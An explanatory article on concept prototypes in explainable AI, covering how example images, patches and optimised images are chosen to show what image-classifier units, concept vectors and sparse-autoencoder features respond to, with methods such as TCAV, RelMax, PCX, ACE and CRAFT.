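# Concept prototypes: examples, patches and optimised images that show what a neural network takes a concept to be

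## What is a concept prototype?

A concept prototype is a picture, or a small set of pictures, that shows what a neural network has learned as a concept such as "striped" or "wheel". Researchers show prototypes to people who want to know what an internal part of a network responds to. The pictures can be whole images from an existing collection, patches cut from such images, or images made by starting with noise and altering it until the network responds strongly. Work on prototypes is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings of neural networks understandable to people, and most of it concerns networks that classify photographs.

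### Layers, units and activations

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable weights, which its makers tune by training it on examples. An image enters the network as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The list then passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer outputs one number for each class the network can assign. The numbers a layer outputs for an image are its activations. If a layer outputs *m* numbers, its activations for an image *x* are a point, written *f(x)* below, in an *m*-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

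Most of this research uses convolutional image networks. In a convolutional layer, a small filter slides across the image and does the same calculation at every position, producing a map of numbers called a channel. A unit is one element of a layer whose response a researcher can measure. In an image network, it is usually a channel, with the activation averaged over positions. Many authors use "neuron" to mean a unit, or a channel at a single position.

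The activation at one position depends only on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. Receptive fields are small in the early layers and grow with depth, because each layer combines neighbouring positions from the layer below. An early unit can respond to part of a wheel's rim but not to the whole wheel.

Networks are also broadly differentiable, so for any activation and any pixel, one can calculate how fast the activation would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. The rates for all the pixels form the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the image to raise the activation.

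Much of the evidence about prototypes comes from one data set, ImageNet, and one network, Inception V1. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the version researchers most often use for training has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a convolutional classifier from Google with around 10,000 units. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, presents pictures for the channels of an Inception V1 trained on ImageNet. The Google Research blog post that announced the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes the layers as building up from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. In layer 3a, the earliest layer in the article's appendix, the receptive fields are so small that each picture is a tiling of one texture.

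### Four things a prototype can show

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, treats a semantic concept as a notion that people can describe in natural language, such as an object, a part such as a leg, a material, a texture or a colour. A network's internal representations may not match these concepts. So before making a picture of a concept, researchers have to choose which quantity inside the network to treat as the concept. There are four common choices, each of which assigns every image *x* a number *s(x)*, called the concept score.

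The simplest choice is a single unit, with *s(x)* equal to the unit's activation. Some units in the early layers of Inception V1 suit this well because they respond to curves and little else. Polysemantic units do not, because they respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* shows that unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

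AISafety.info's explainer *What are polysemantic neurons* discusses a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It concludes that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars don't share some hidden quality. If the unit tracked sleekness, for example, a large batch of images that activate it strongly should include ferrets and snakes, but the explainer reports that researchers who ran experiments of this kind found only cats and cars.

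*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives figures for the same problem in language models. Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per unit in a small language model. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 units of GPT-2, an older model, but only 5,203 explanations (under 2%) captured more than half of the variance.

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more features of its input than the layer has units by spreading each feature over many units, so that every unit takes part in many features. Polysemanticity is observed in individual units and could have other causes. For example, a layer with no more features than units could still have polysemantic units if the features lay along directions that were not aligned with individual units.

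This is a reason to look at directions in activation space. Each unit is one axis of that space, and any weighted combination of units is a direction in it. *Feature Visualization* reports from experience that random directions often look interpretable, though less often than the axes do.

A concept vector, or CAV (for "concept activation vector"), is a direction that an analyst finds with the help of examples. The recipe comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst interested in stripes gathers photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. The concept set can be small; some of the paper's experiments used 30 images. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of points apart. Such a classifier amounts to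 a flat boundary in activation space, with most of the striped images on one side. The concept vector *v* is the arrow at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side. The score is the dot product of the two vectors:

*s(x) = v · f(x)*

If *v* has length one, this is the distance of *f(x)* from the boundary, up to a constant that is the same for all images. Kim and colleagues sort pictures by the cosine of the angle between *v* and *f(x)*, which does not depend on the length of *f(x)*.

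The recipe returns a vector for any images, even two random sets of photographs, because those also have a boundary between them. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random images, and accept a concept only if its measured influence on a class prediction stays consistent across the runs. The vector also depends on the counterexamples. Training on stripes against dots and meshes, instead of against random photographs, gives a different direction, which has more to do with what sets stripes apart from other textures.

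Concept vectors confine the analyst to concepts that somebody thought of in advance. A mined concept has no such limit, because an algorithm searches the activations for structure and people name what it finds afterwards. In ACE, one of the methods that Schwalbe reviews, the algorithm sorts the activations of image segments into clusters, and each cluster counts as a concept. A natural score is closeness to the cluster's centre *c*:

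*s(x) = −‖f(x) − c‖*

Other mining methods break the activations down into a few directions and score each image by its weight on a direction.

An SAE feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. From *f(x)* it computes a list of numbers *z₁, z₂, …*, usually far more than the layer has units, and then rebuilds *f(x)* as the sum *z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …*, where each *d* is a fixed direction. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and keeps most of the *z*'s at zero, so each image uses only a few directions. Each direction is a feature with score *s(x) = zᵢ*, and like a mined concept, it has no name at first. The list is long to allow for superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has units.

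### Examples, patches and optimised images

A formula for *s(x)* does not show what the score tracks. Schwalbe introduces concept prototypes to aid manual inspection by giving people an impression of how a model "perceives" a concept. The motive is partly practical, because the review is concerned with safety assessment, and Schwalbe notes that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, treats manual inspection of algorithms as an important measure. Schwalbe classes prototypes as qualitative analysis, separate from quantities such as the accuracy of the classifier behind a concept vector, and lists three ways to produce them: providing examples, providing patches, or optimising a candidate image.

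A researcher with a concept vector for "striped" in a middle layer of Inception V1 can find examples by computing *s(x)* for every photograph in ImageNet and displaying, say, the nine with the highest scores. These top examples would ideally show zebras, tigers, deckchairs and shirts.

To get patches, the researcher cuts the photographs into pieces, enlarges each piece to the network's input size, and ranks the pieces by the same score. A patch can then show a zebra's flank without the legs, the mane or the grass behind it.

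To get an optimised image, the researcher starts from random noise, computes the gradient of *s(x)* with respect to the pixels, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this many times. This procedure is called activation maximisation, and DeepDream is its best-known variety. The result might be a field of stripes that belongs to no object.

That run is hypothetical. Kim and colleagues did use their vectors both to sort photographs and to optimise images, but for different concepts. Their paper shows sorted photographs for "CEO" and "model women", and optimised images for knitted texture, corgis and huskies.

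The photographs, the patches and the optimised image all come from one function *s*, but a person may well interpret them differently. If the photographs all show zebras on grass, *s* might be scoring stripes, zebras or savannah. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation helps here because it can separate what causes a response from what merely goes along with the cause. However, the optimised image may resemble nothing the network receives in use.

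### Typical and extreme prototypes

The meaning of "prototype" in psychology fits most of these pictures badly. In *Principles of Categorization*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch uses the word for the members of a category that people judge to be its clearest cases. A robin, for example, is a much clearer case of a bird than a penguin is.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied what makes an item a clear example of its category. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 everyday items, twenty from each of six categories such as furniture and fruit. They then scored each item by counting, for each of its attributes, how many items in the category shared it, and adding up the counts. Items with high scores were also the ones other people had already rated as good examples. Chair came at the top of the furniture list and telephone at the bottom. Further experiments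 showed that good examples have little in common with neighbouring categories.

A prototype in this sense is near the middle of its category. Rosch compares centrality to the mean and the mode, and cites findings that when members vary in some measurable attribute, the prototypical ones have the average value, so the most prototypical dog is much smaller than the largest one.

Researchers choose top examples and generate optimised images to score as high as possible, so these prototypes can be far from typical. Suppose a layer has only two units, photographs of striped things cluster around the point (3, 1) in its activation space, and *v* points along the first axis. A photograph at (3, 1) is a typical prototype. The top example might be an odd photograph at (7, 4), and an optimised image might reach (30, 12), where no photograph ever lands. Both are extreme prototypes. A dot product with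 *v* has no upper limit, so an input further along *v* always scores higher. When the score is instead based on distance from the centre of a mined cluster, an input exactly at the centre scores highest, so the highest-scoring input is also the most typical.

Rosch's account also suggests why the two are easy to confuse. Her prototypes have much in common with members of their own category and little with members of others, and these two properties went together in the natural categories she studied. A linear classifier's score measures only how far an image is from the boundary, on the concept's side. An image with an extreme score is therefore clearly unlike the random photographs, but it may not closely resemble the other striped images.

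The literature mixes up typical inputs and inputs that produce the strongest output. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018) offers prototypes as a way to obtain a "typical" image of the digit 5, but then computes them by searching for the input that maximises an output, such as an image that is "maximally dog-like". Elsewhere, the survey says that the sample closest to the average can count as the most representative, which is closer to Rosch's idea.

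A researcher can get extreme prototypes by taking the whole images or patches with the highest scores, or typical ones by taking those nearest the centre of the concept's activations. A data set also lets the researcher look at examples across the whole range of scores in between. Optimisation usually gives "just one extremely positive example", in the words of *Feature Visualization*, but it can also produce more typical ones. The article describes how Wei and colleagues recorded activations over the training set, clustered them, and optimised images towards the cluster centres, which yields something closer to a typical prototype for each cluster.

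Rosch calls *the* prototype of a category a "convenient grammatical fiction", because the evidence consists of judgements of degree. The same caution applies to a unit or a concept vector. The score *s(x)* has a value for every possible image, but prototypes show only a handful of images, usually from the very top of the range. What can a person infer about *s(x)* from so few images?

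## How are example images chosen to stand for a concept?

How much a person can infer from a handful of images depends on how a researcher picked them. The standard way to find top examples is to run a data set through the network, sort the images by their concept score *s(x)*, and show the first few. The same procedure works for all four kinds of concept score. But the researcher still has to make several choices, each of which can change which images rank highest. The number of images also matters, because a hard cut-off introduces its own bias.

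### Which images to search

A search can only return images that are in the data set. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks, CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. One SAE feature of CLIP responds to the Rio de Janeiro cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Stevens and colleagues looked for a similar feature in DINOv2 and found one that also responded to the Brazilian images. However, its top examples in ImageNet were lamps, so anyone who had tested it only on pictures of Brazil could easily have named it "Brazil" by mistake.

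A data set can also fail to reveal something the network has learned. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, looked for groups of images that a small classifier treats as similar. They searched the same network twice, once with the training images of CIFAR-10 (a collection of small pictures in ten classes) and once with the test images. Both searches found a group of red trucks, but only the search with training images found a group of night scenes.

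### One number per image

There are other ways to turn a channel's map of activations into a single score besides averaging over positions. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe two common choices: adding up the activations over all positions, or taking the largest one. If all images have the same size, adding up ranks them in the same order as averaging.

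Suppose a unit responds to stripes and has 49 positions in a seven-by-seven grid. In a photograph of a harbour with one small striped flag, its activation is 20 at one position and zero everywhere else. In a photograph of a striped tablecloth that fills the frame, its activation is 3 at every position. Ranking the photographs by maximum activation puts the harbour first, by 20 to 3, while ranking them by average activation puts the tablecloth first, by 3 to about 0.4.

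The tablecloth is easier to interpret because the concept appears throughout it, whereas with the harbour the viewer has to guess which detail caused the response. Achtibat and colleagues argue that the maximum is still usable if the display highlights the region responsible. They also cite Chen, Bei and Rudin, who found that the sum works better for lower-level concepts and the maximum for higher-level ones.

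Summing a unit's activations across an image can give a misleading ranking in layers that output negative numbers. If a unit has an activation of 5 at 20 positions and −4 at the other 29, the sum is −16, and the image ranks below one where the unit's activation is zero everywhere. Setting negative activations to zero before adding avoids this.

Bäuerle and colleagues compared the options in an early layer of Inception V3, a successor to Inception V1. With averages, photographs of objects on an artificial white background formed their own groups. They were grouped with photographs that merely contained a bright area when maxima were used, presumably because a small white patch can produce as high a maximum as a white background. Averages combined with standard deviations separated the two kinds of photograph best.

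Concept vectors can also depend on where a concept appears in an image. Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer, so that each channel at each position becomes a separate entry of *f(x)*. A layer with 49 positions and 800 channels gives a vector of 39,200 numbers. Because the concept vector has separate weights for each position, stripes in the lower left corner may score differently from the same stripes in the upper right.

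### Dot product or cosine

For a concept vector *v* of length one, the dot product *v · f(x)* equals the cosine of the angle between *v* and *f(x)*, multiplied by the length of *f(x)*. The two scores can order the same images very differently. Take a layer with only two units, the concept vector (0.6, 0.8), and three images:

| Image | Activations | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
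| A | (6, 0) | 6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| B | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | (0, 5) | 5 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The dot product ranks the images C, A, B, and the cosine ranks them B, C, A. Image B is first by cosine because its activations point exactly along the concept vector, but last by dot product because they are weak. Image A has only a moderate cosine, but its activations are so large that it ranks above B by dot product.

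The dot product can therefore favour images that strongly activate the whole layer, whatever they show, while the cosine can favour images that barely activate it. For example, an image at (0.03, 0.04) would tie with B for first place. The image with the highest cosine may also be atypical of the concept. In the earlier example, with striped photographs around (3, 1) and *v* along the first axis, an image at the centre of the cluster has a cosine of 0.95, while an image that activates the layer only weakly, at (0.5, 0), has a cosine of 1.

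Kim and colleagues used the cosine to check whether their concept vectors matched the intended concepts. They trained a vector on ImageNet pictures for "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes that they had not used to train it. The top three were all pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties a CEO may wear. They also sorted pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", and the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

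These results suggest that the vectors capture something that carries over to new images, but they don't show what it is. If most of the CEO pictures showed men in suits, the vector might stand for suits, dark cloth or formal portraits, and any of these could rank pinstripes first. The top three pictures are also weak evidence, because a vector trained on random photographs would have a top three too, and a viewer might well see a theme in them. The link between CEOs and pinstripes might also come more from the example pictures than from the network. Kim and colleagues suggest using such sorting to reveal biases in the images used to train a concept vector.

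### Near-duplicates and clusters

Two photos of the same zebra taken a second apart will usually produce almost the same activations, so they get almost the same score and tend to rank next to each other. Nine top examples may therefore contain much less information than nine independent pictures would.

One remedy is to go down the list and skip any image too similar to one already chosen. The measure of similarity affects which images are removed. Comparing pixels removes copies and near-copies. Comparing activations may also remove images that look different to a person but produce similar activations in the network, and those are especially useful for working out what the network has grouped together.

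Even without duplicates, the top of the list may show only one form of a concept. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a unit for apples, which might respond to green, yellow and red apples, whole or cut in half. If red apples score slightly higher, a short list may contain only red apples. They describe an earlier algorithm, Multifaceted Feature Visualization, which clusters images by their activations so that the display can include images from several clusters.

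Clustering can also replace the ranking. Bäuerle and colleagues argue that focusing on the highest activations of single units misses concepts that a layer represents through moderate activations of many units. They instead look for neural activation patterns, which are groups of images with similar activations across a whole layer.

One method of finding groups of images first reduces each channel to one or two numbers per image, usually the average over positions. It then divides each unit's activations by their largest absolute value in the data set, so that a unit with a range of 0 to 10 does not outweigh one with a range of 0 to 1. Finally, the HDBSCAN algorithm finds dense groups of images without requiring the number of groups to be set in advance. The display starts with the images that belong most firmly to each group, so these are closer to typical prototypes than to extreme ones.

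In the first layer of a network for handwritten digits, this produced separate groups for left-leaning, right-leaning and upright ones. In a late layer of ResNet50 V2, an ImageNet classifier, it produced a group of people holding fish. Bäuerle and colleagues found that almost all the ImageNet training images for the tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding the fish, so the network may have learned the context instead of the animal.

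The method also has limitations. HDBSCAN puts each image in at most one group per layer, although a photograph of a striped cat on a sofa contains several concepts. Early layers yielded fewer groups, which were harder to interpret. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that this is because images may share some colours and line segments but rarely share the whole mixture. The groups also depend on which images are sampled, and most of the ImageNet experiments used 1% of the 1.2 million training images.

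### Ranking by relevance

Achtibat and colleagues also object to ranking images by activation, because an image can activate a unit strongly even if the unit has little effect on the network's output. They propose ranking images by relevance, which measures how much a unit contributes to a particular output, and call this Relevance Maximization, or RelMax.

The relevance values come from their method of Concept Relevance Propagation, which works backwards from the output. Suppose two units, P and Q, both have an activation of 2, and the output for the class "laptop" is 3 times P minus Q, which gives 4. P contributed 6 and Q contributed −2, and these are their relevances. The method then divides the relevance of each unit among the units in the layer below, in proportion to their contributions:

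*Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ*

Here *Rⱼ* is the relevance of the higher unit *j*, *zᵢⱼ* is what the lower unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, and *zⱼ* is the sum of these contributions over all lower units. A lower unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the higher units. In this basic form, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

P and Q are equally active in this example, but P is evidence for a laptop and Q is evidence against one. The weights, and therefore the relevances, would be different for another class, so RelMax can give a separate set of top examples for each class that a unit helps to recognise. As with activations, the researcher can add up relevance over positions or take the maximum.

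Achtibat and colleagues found a real case of this kind in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. Four units in a late layer respond to buttons, and for a picture of a remote control their activation maps look partly alike, but their relevances differ. For the class "remote control", the two units whose examples show round buttons have mostly positive relevance, a unit whose examples show keyboard layouts has negative relevance, and the fourth has no relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs of the first three are nearly reversed. The fourth is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Someone who looked only at activations might have thought the four units were redundant.

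In another case, the choice of examples changed how the researchers described several units of VGG-16 that were relevant to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The top examples by activation suggested that the units respond to white strokes, while the top examples by relevance suggested that the network mainly uses them to detect white strokes in written characters. For one of these units, examples for other classes suggested that the network also uses it to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web.

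"White strokes" and "written characters" can both be valid descriptions, because activation shows what a unit responds to and relevance shows when that response matters for a given class. If a unit responded to car bodies but this never affected any class, RelMax would leave the cars out even though the response is real. RelMax also needs an output to start from, which is less straightforward for a network such as DINOv2 that was not trained to assign classes. The researchers who described these units knew which method had chosen each image. Their test with non-experts compared examples and heatmaps together with four kinds of heatmap alone, so it does not show whether people learn more from relevance than from activation.

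### Typical images of a class

RelMax still picks extreme prototypes, because it shows the images with the highest relevance. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) uses relevance to find typical ones. Its method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), starts with all the training images of one class. For each image, it computes the relevance of every unit in a layer to the network's prediction and collects the results in a vector *ν*. A photograph of a flamingo might have high entries for separate units that respond to feathers, red and water.

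PCX then fits a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of the class. This is a model that describes a cloud of points as several overlapping clusters:

*p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …*

Each *N* is a bell-shaped distribution with mean *μ* and a spread given by *Σ*, and each *λ* is the cluster's share of the class. The mean may not match any real image's vector, so PCX displays the training image closest to the mean. One of the flamingo prototypes, for example, shows flamingos standing in water.

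The difference *ν − μ* shows how a new image departs from the prototype. For one flamingo photograph, the network relied more on water and less on red than usual. A PCX prototype therefore represents a typical way of recognising a class, usually through several concepts. Dreyer and colleagues return to RelMax examples to show what each concept is.

The table compares prototypes based on relevance with prototypes based on activations for 20 ImageNet classes. It lists results for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, in that order, averaged over layers. Higher values are better throughout.

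| Measure | Relevance | Activation, average | Activation, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 |
| Sparseness | 37.1 / 36.6 / 37.0 | 11.4 / 12.2 / 24.0 | 7.1 / 4.9 / 9.8 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 |

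Faithfulness measures how far the class output falls when the researchers switch off the units that matter most to the nearest prototype. Stability measures how similar the prototypes are across different subsets of the images. Sparseness is high when a prototype depends on few units, which makes the prototype easier to interpret. Coverage measures how often the prototypes assign new images to the right class out of eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat. Outlier detection measures how well the mixture recognises images from the other classes in such a group, where chance gives a score of 50.

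Relevance does much better than activations on coverage and outlier detection, a little better on faithfulness, and mostly worse on stability. Some of the gain in coverage may arise because PCX computes relevance backwards from a class output, so the relevance vectors already contain information about the class, whereas activations do not depend on any choice of output.

PCX can also flag images unlike anything in the training data. For networks trained to recognise bird species, it scored 98.0 on average, compared with 92.0 for the best of three dedicated methods. For networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, one of those methods did slightly better than PCX.

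An image chosen as typical of a class can reflect flaws in that class's data. Dreyer and colleagues found prototypes that showed tigers for the class "tiger cat" and buses for "passenger car", because the data set contains tigers and buses mislabelled this way. The most characteristic concept of the prototype for "carton" was a watermark in Chinese.

The number of clusters, which the researcher has to set by hand, also affects which prototypes emerge. The training images for "carton" include a group of cats sitting in boxes, and the network uses features of the cats to recognise the carton. These images are outliers when there are few clusters but get their own prototype when there are more. Adding clusters raised coverage but lowered stability, and it did not significantly improve faithfulness. Small classes may also have too few images to estimate the spread of each cluster reliably.

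### Examples for SAE features

SAE features have no names at first, so researchers depend heavily on examples to work out what they track. Recent work on vision models still relies mainly on the simplest method, which is to take the top examples by activation. *SPARC* (2025) shows the ten images that activate each feature most, side by side for DINO, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. Under one training setup, each feature was active in all three or in none. Under another, a feature could have top examples in one and none in the others. Matches between the three sets are partly a product of training, which aims to align the features.

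*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) measures each feature's concept coverage, which is how often a given concept recurs among the images that activate the feature most. The top images for one feature shared all the concepts considered, while those for another shared only some visual attributes, such as a white throat and black eyes. High coverage is weak evidence that a feature responds to a concept if that concept is common throughout the data set. If nine in ten of its images showed animals with black eyes, nine in ten top examples would be expected to show them even for a feature that had nothing to do with eyes.

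Many of these autoencoders work on patches of an image rather than the whole image. They use activations from vision transformers, networks that divide an image into a grid of patches and compute a separate list of activations for each patch. The autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, turns the 768 activations of a patch into 8,192 features. It first subtracts the average activation, so the features describe how a patch differs from the average. Something nearly all the training patches share could therefore be hard to find among the top examples.

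Stevens and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on 100 million patch activations. A user marks part of a picture, such as the wing of a blue jay. The program adds up each feature's activation across the marked patches, picks the features with the highest totals, and retrieves the ImageNet images that activate each of them most. It highlights the patches where the feature is active, so the viewer can see that the images share blue feathers without having to guess from whole photographs of birds.

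Stevens and colleagues then tested this interpretation by reducing the feature inside the network. A classifier that had recognised the blue jay now predicted Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. Reducing a feature for yellow feathers likewise changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. This is better evidence than the examples alone, because it shows that the feature affects the prediction as its name suggests. But the researchers found these few cases by exploring features manually, so the results do not establish how often a name based on top examples would correctly predict a feature's effect.

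## What do image patches add to whole images?

A whole photograph does not show which part raised the concept score. For example, Bäuerle and colleagues found photographs of people holding fish, but the network could be responding to the fish, the hands or the pose. A patch that shows only scales would rule out some of these possibilities. But a researcher has to find out which part of the photograph matters before making such a patch, and the usual methods can get this wrong.

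### Four ways to cut a patch

The most cautious way to choose a patch is to crop the image to the receptive field of the position where a channel's activation is highest, so that the patch includes everything that affected that activation. In deep layers, however, a receptive field can cover the whole photograph, so cropping to it removes nothing.

Thresholding the activation map gives tighter patches. If a layer turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid, each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The researcher enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolation, keeps the pixels with the highest values (say, the top 5%) and draws a rectangle around them. The method assumes that each activation depends mainly on the pixels in its own square.

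Both methods cut the image after the network has processed all of it. The alternative is to cut the image first and run each piece through the network separately. A segmentation algorithm cuts along changes in colour and brightness, so a piece may be a wheel or a stretch of sky. Fixed crops are rectangles of a set size, placed without regard to what the image shows.

Cutting out a patch before scoring it makes the score measure a unit's response to the patch alone. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 at the flag in a photograph of a harbour, but only 4 when the network receives the flag alone, because the mast and the sky also contributed. A patch cut from the whole photograph where the activation map peaks would show the flag but hide the contribution of the mast and the sky.

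### Clusters of segments

Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) is a method for mining concepts from segments, which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. It explains one class at a time. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3, using these steps:

1. Take 50 training photographs of the class and divide each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to show objects, and the small ones parts, textures or colours. This gives about 7,250 segments per class.
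2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size and fill the rest of the frame with grey.
3. Run every segment through the network and record its activations in a late layer.
4. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and adjusts the centres until they settle.
5. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and discard clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs. A lawn in a single photograph of a police van, for example, can produce many similar segments without being common in the class.
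6. Train a concept vector on each remaining cluster and calculate its importance for the class.

The importance measure, the TCAV score, is the fraction of the class's images for which the class output would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the concept vector. If the output would rise for 45 of 50 images, the score is 0.9, however small the increases. *FastCAV* (2025) used a faster method to compute the concept vectors and concluded that this method was suitable for ACE.

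Because ACE keeps the segments nearest to each centre, its patches are closer to typical prototypes than to extreme ones. For police vans, the most important clusters included tyres and the police logo, while asphalt was unimportant. For carousels, the lights were more important than the seats. For basketball, the players' jerseys were more important than the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 basketball training images they checked. Whole photographs of a basketball game would show the jerseys too, but a viewer would probably assume that the ball mattered most.

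Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether people could make sense of the clusters. Thirty participants saw sets of six images and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. In a second test, they saw four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class, each with its source photograph. They chose the cluster as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time, then described it in one word. On average, 56% of the descriptions were the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% were among the two most common. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

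These results show that the segments in a cluster resemble each other, but not that the network uses the property people named, because the participants judged only the pictures. The near-perfect scores for both kinds of concept also suggest that the tests were easy.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the network uses these concepts by adding and removing image segments. They took 1,000 new images, assigned each segment to its nearest concept, and added or removed concepts in order of importance. Adding the top five concepts was enough for the network to reach about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing the top five made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. They compared these results with adding and removing concepts in random and reverse order, which matters because removing any part of an image could lower accuracy.

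They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, and more than 40% for over half the classes. Chance is 0.1%. The network therefore often needs only pieces of zebra skin, without a zebra's shape, to classify an image as "zebra", which would be hard to learn from photographs of complete zebras.

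ACE sometimes finds clusters that look incoherent, although none of these were among the top five for any class. It can also find several clusters that look like the same concept to a person. For one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny sea separately, and all three were important. The network may represent the three surfaces differently, or the algorithm may have split one concept into three.

### What enlarging and filling do

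The second step of ACE enlarges each segment to fill the frame before the network receives it. When ACE divides a photograph into 80 segments, the average segment covers one eightieth of the area, so its width and height must grow about ninefold. Stripes two pixels wide become 18 pixels wide, and a unit that responds to fine stripes may not respond to broad ones. ACE also doesn't preserve the segment's proportions, so a tall, thin pole becomes much wider. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the method works best with networks that are robust to such changes.

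Enlarging patches also has the benefit of letting ACE group objects of different sizes. ACE grouped two car windows together although one was twice as big as the other, because both filled the frame after resizing. But the cluster is therefore weak evidence of whether the network treats large and small windows alike in ordinary photographs.

The filling is harder to justify. Segments have irregular outlines but the network needs a full rectangle, so ACE fills the rest with a mid-grey that the network receives as zero. Zero is still an input, and the border between the segment and the grey forms an edge that was not in the photograph. Two segments could land in the same cluster partly because they have similar outlines. A segment of grey asphalt could blend into the filling and lose its outline.

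In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) argue that such filling can bias the explanations. Their method uses rectangular crops instead, which need no filling. The crops still need enlarging, but many current networks train on enlarged crops, so these are closer than filled patches to the images the network has learned from. However, a rectangular crop rarely contains only one thing.

### Crops that contain several concepts

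CRAFT can handle mixed crops because it does not have to put each one in a single cluster. It collects images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, because using only correct cases could hide important errors. It then takes random crops of these images and records their activations in one layer, averaged over positions.

The activations form a table *A* with one row for each of *n* crops and one column for each of *p* units. CRAFT approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones, a procedure called non-negative matrix factorisation:

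*A ≈ UWᵀ, where U and W minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² and contain no negative numbers*

*W* is a *p* × *r* matrix, and each column is a direction in activation space that represents one concept. *U* is an *n* × *r* matrix, and each entry is the score of one crop on one concept. The number of concepts, *r*, is much smaller than *n* or *p*; Fel and colleagues used 25.

Suppose a layer has three units, and CRAFT has found the directions (2, 0, 1) for saw blades and (0, 3, 1) for jeans. A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) is twice the first direction plus once the second, so it scores 2 for saw blades and 1 for jeans. CRAFT allows no negative numbers, so concepts can't cancel each other out. This makes the sum easier to read, but it requires a layer whose activations are never negative.

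CRAFT shows a concept by displaying the crops that score highest on it, which are extreme prototypes. For the class "chain saw", Fel and colleagues interpret the concepts as the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If a concept is still hard to interpret, CRAFT can break it down further by taking the 10% of crops that score highest on it and repeating the factorisation in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's parts.

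To measure how important each concept is, CRAFT multiplies the concept scores by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered scores, and runs the rest of the network on them. A concept's importance, called its total Sobol index, is the share of the output's variance that would remain on average if all the other concepts stayed fixed. For example, if the output were *3M₁ + M₂*, where *M₁* and *M₂* are the random numbers for two concepts, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. In tests on more than 100,000 images, adding or removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices changed the class output faster than using the order of their TCAV scores.

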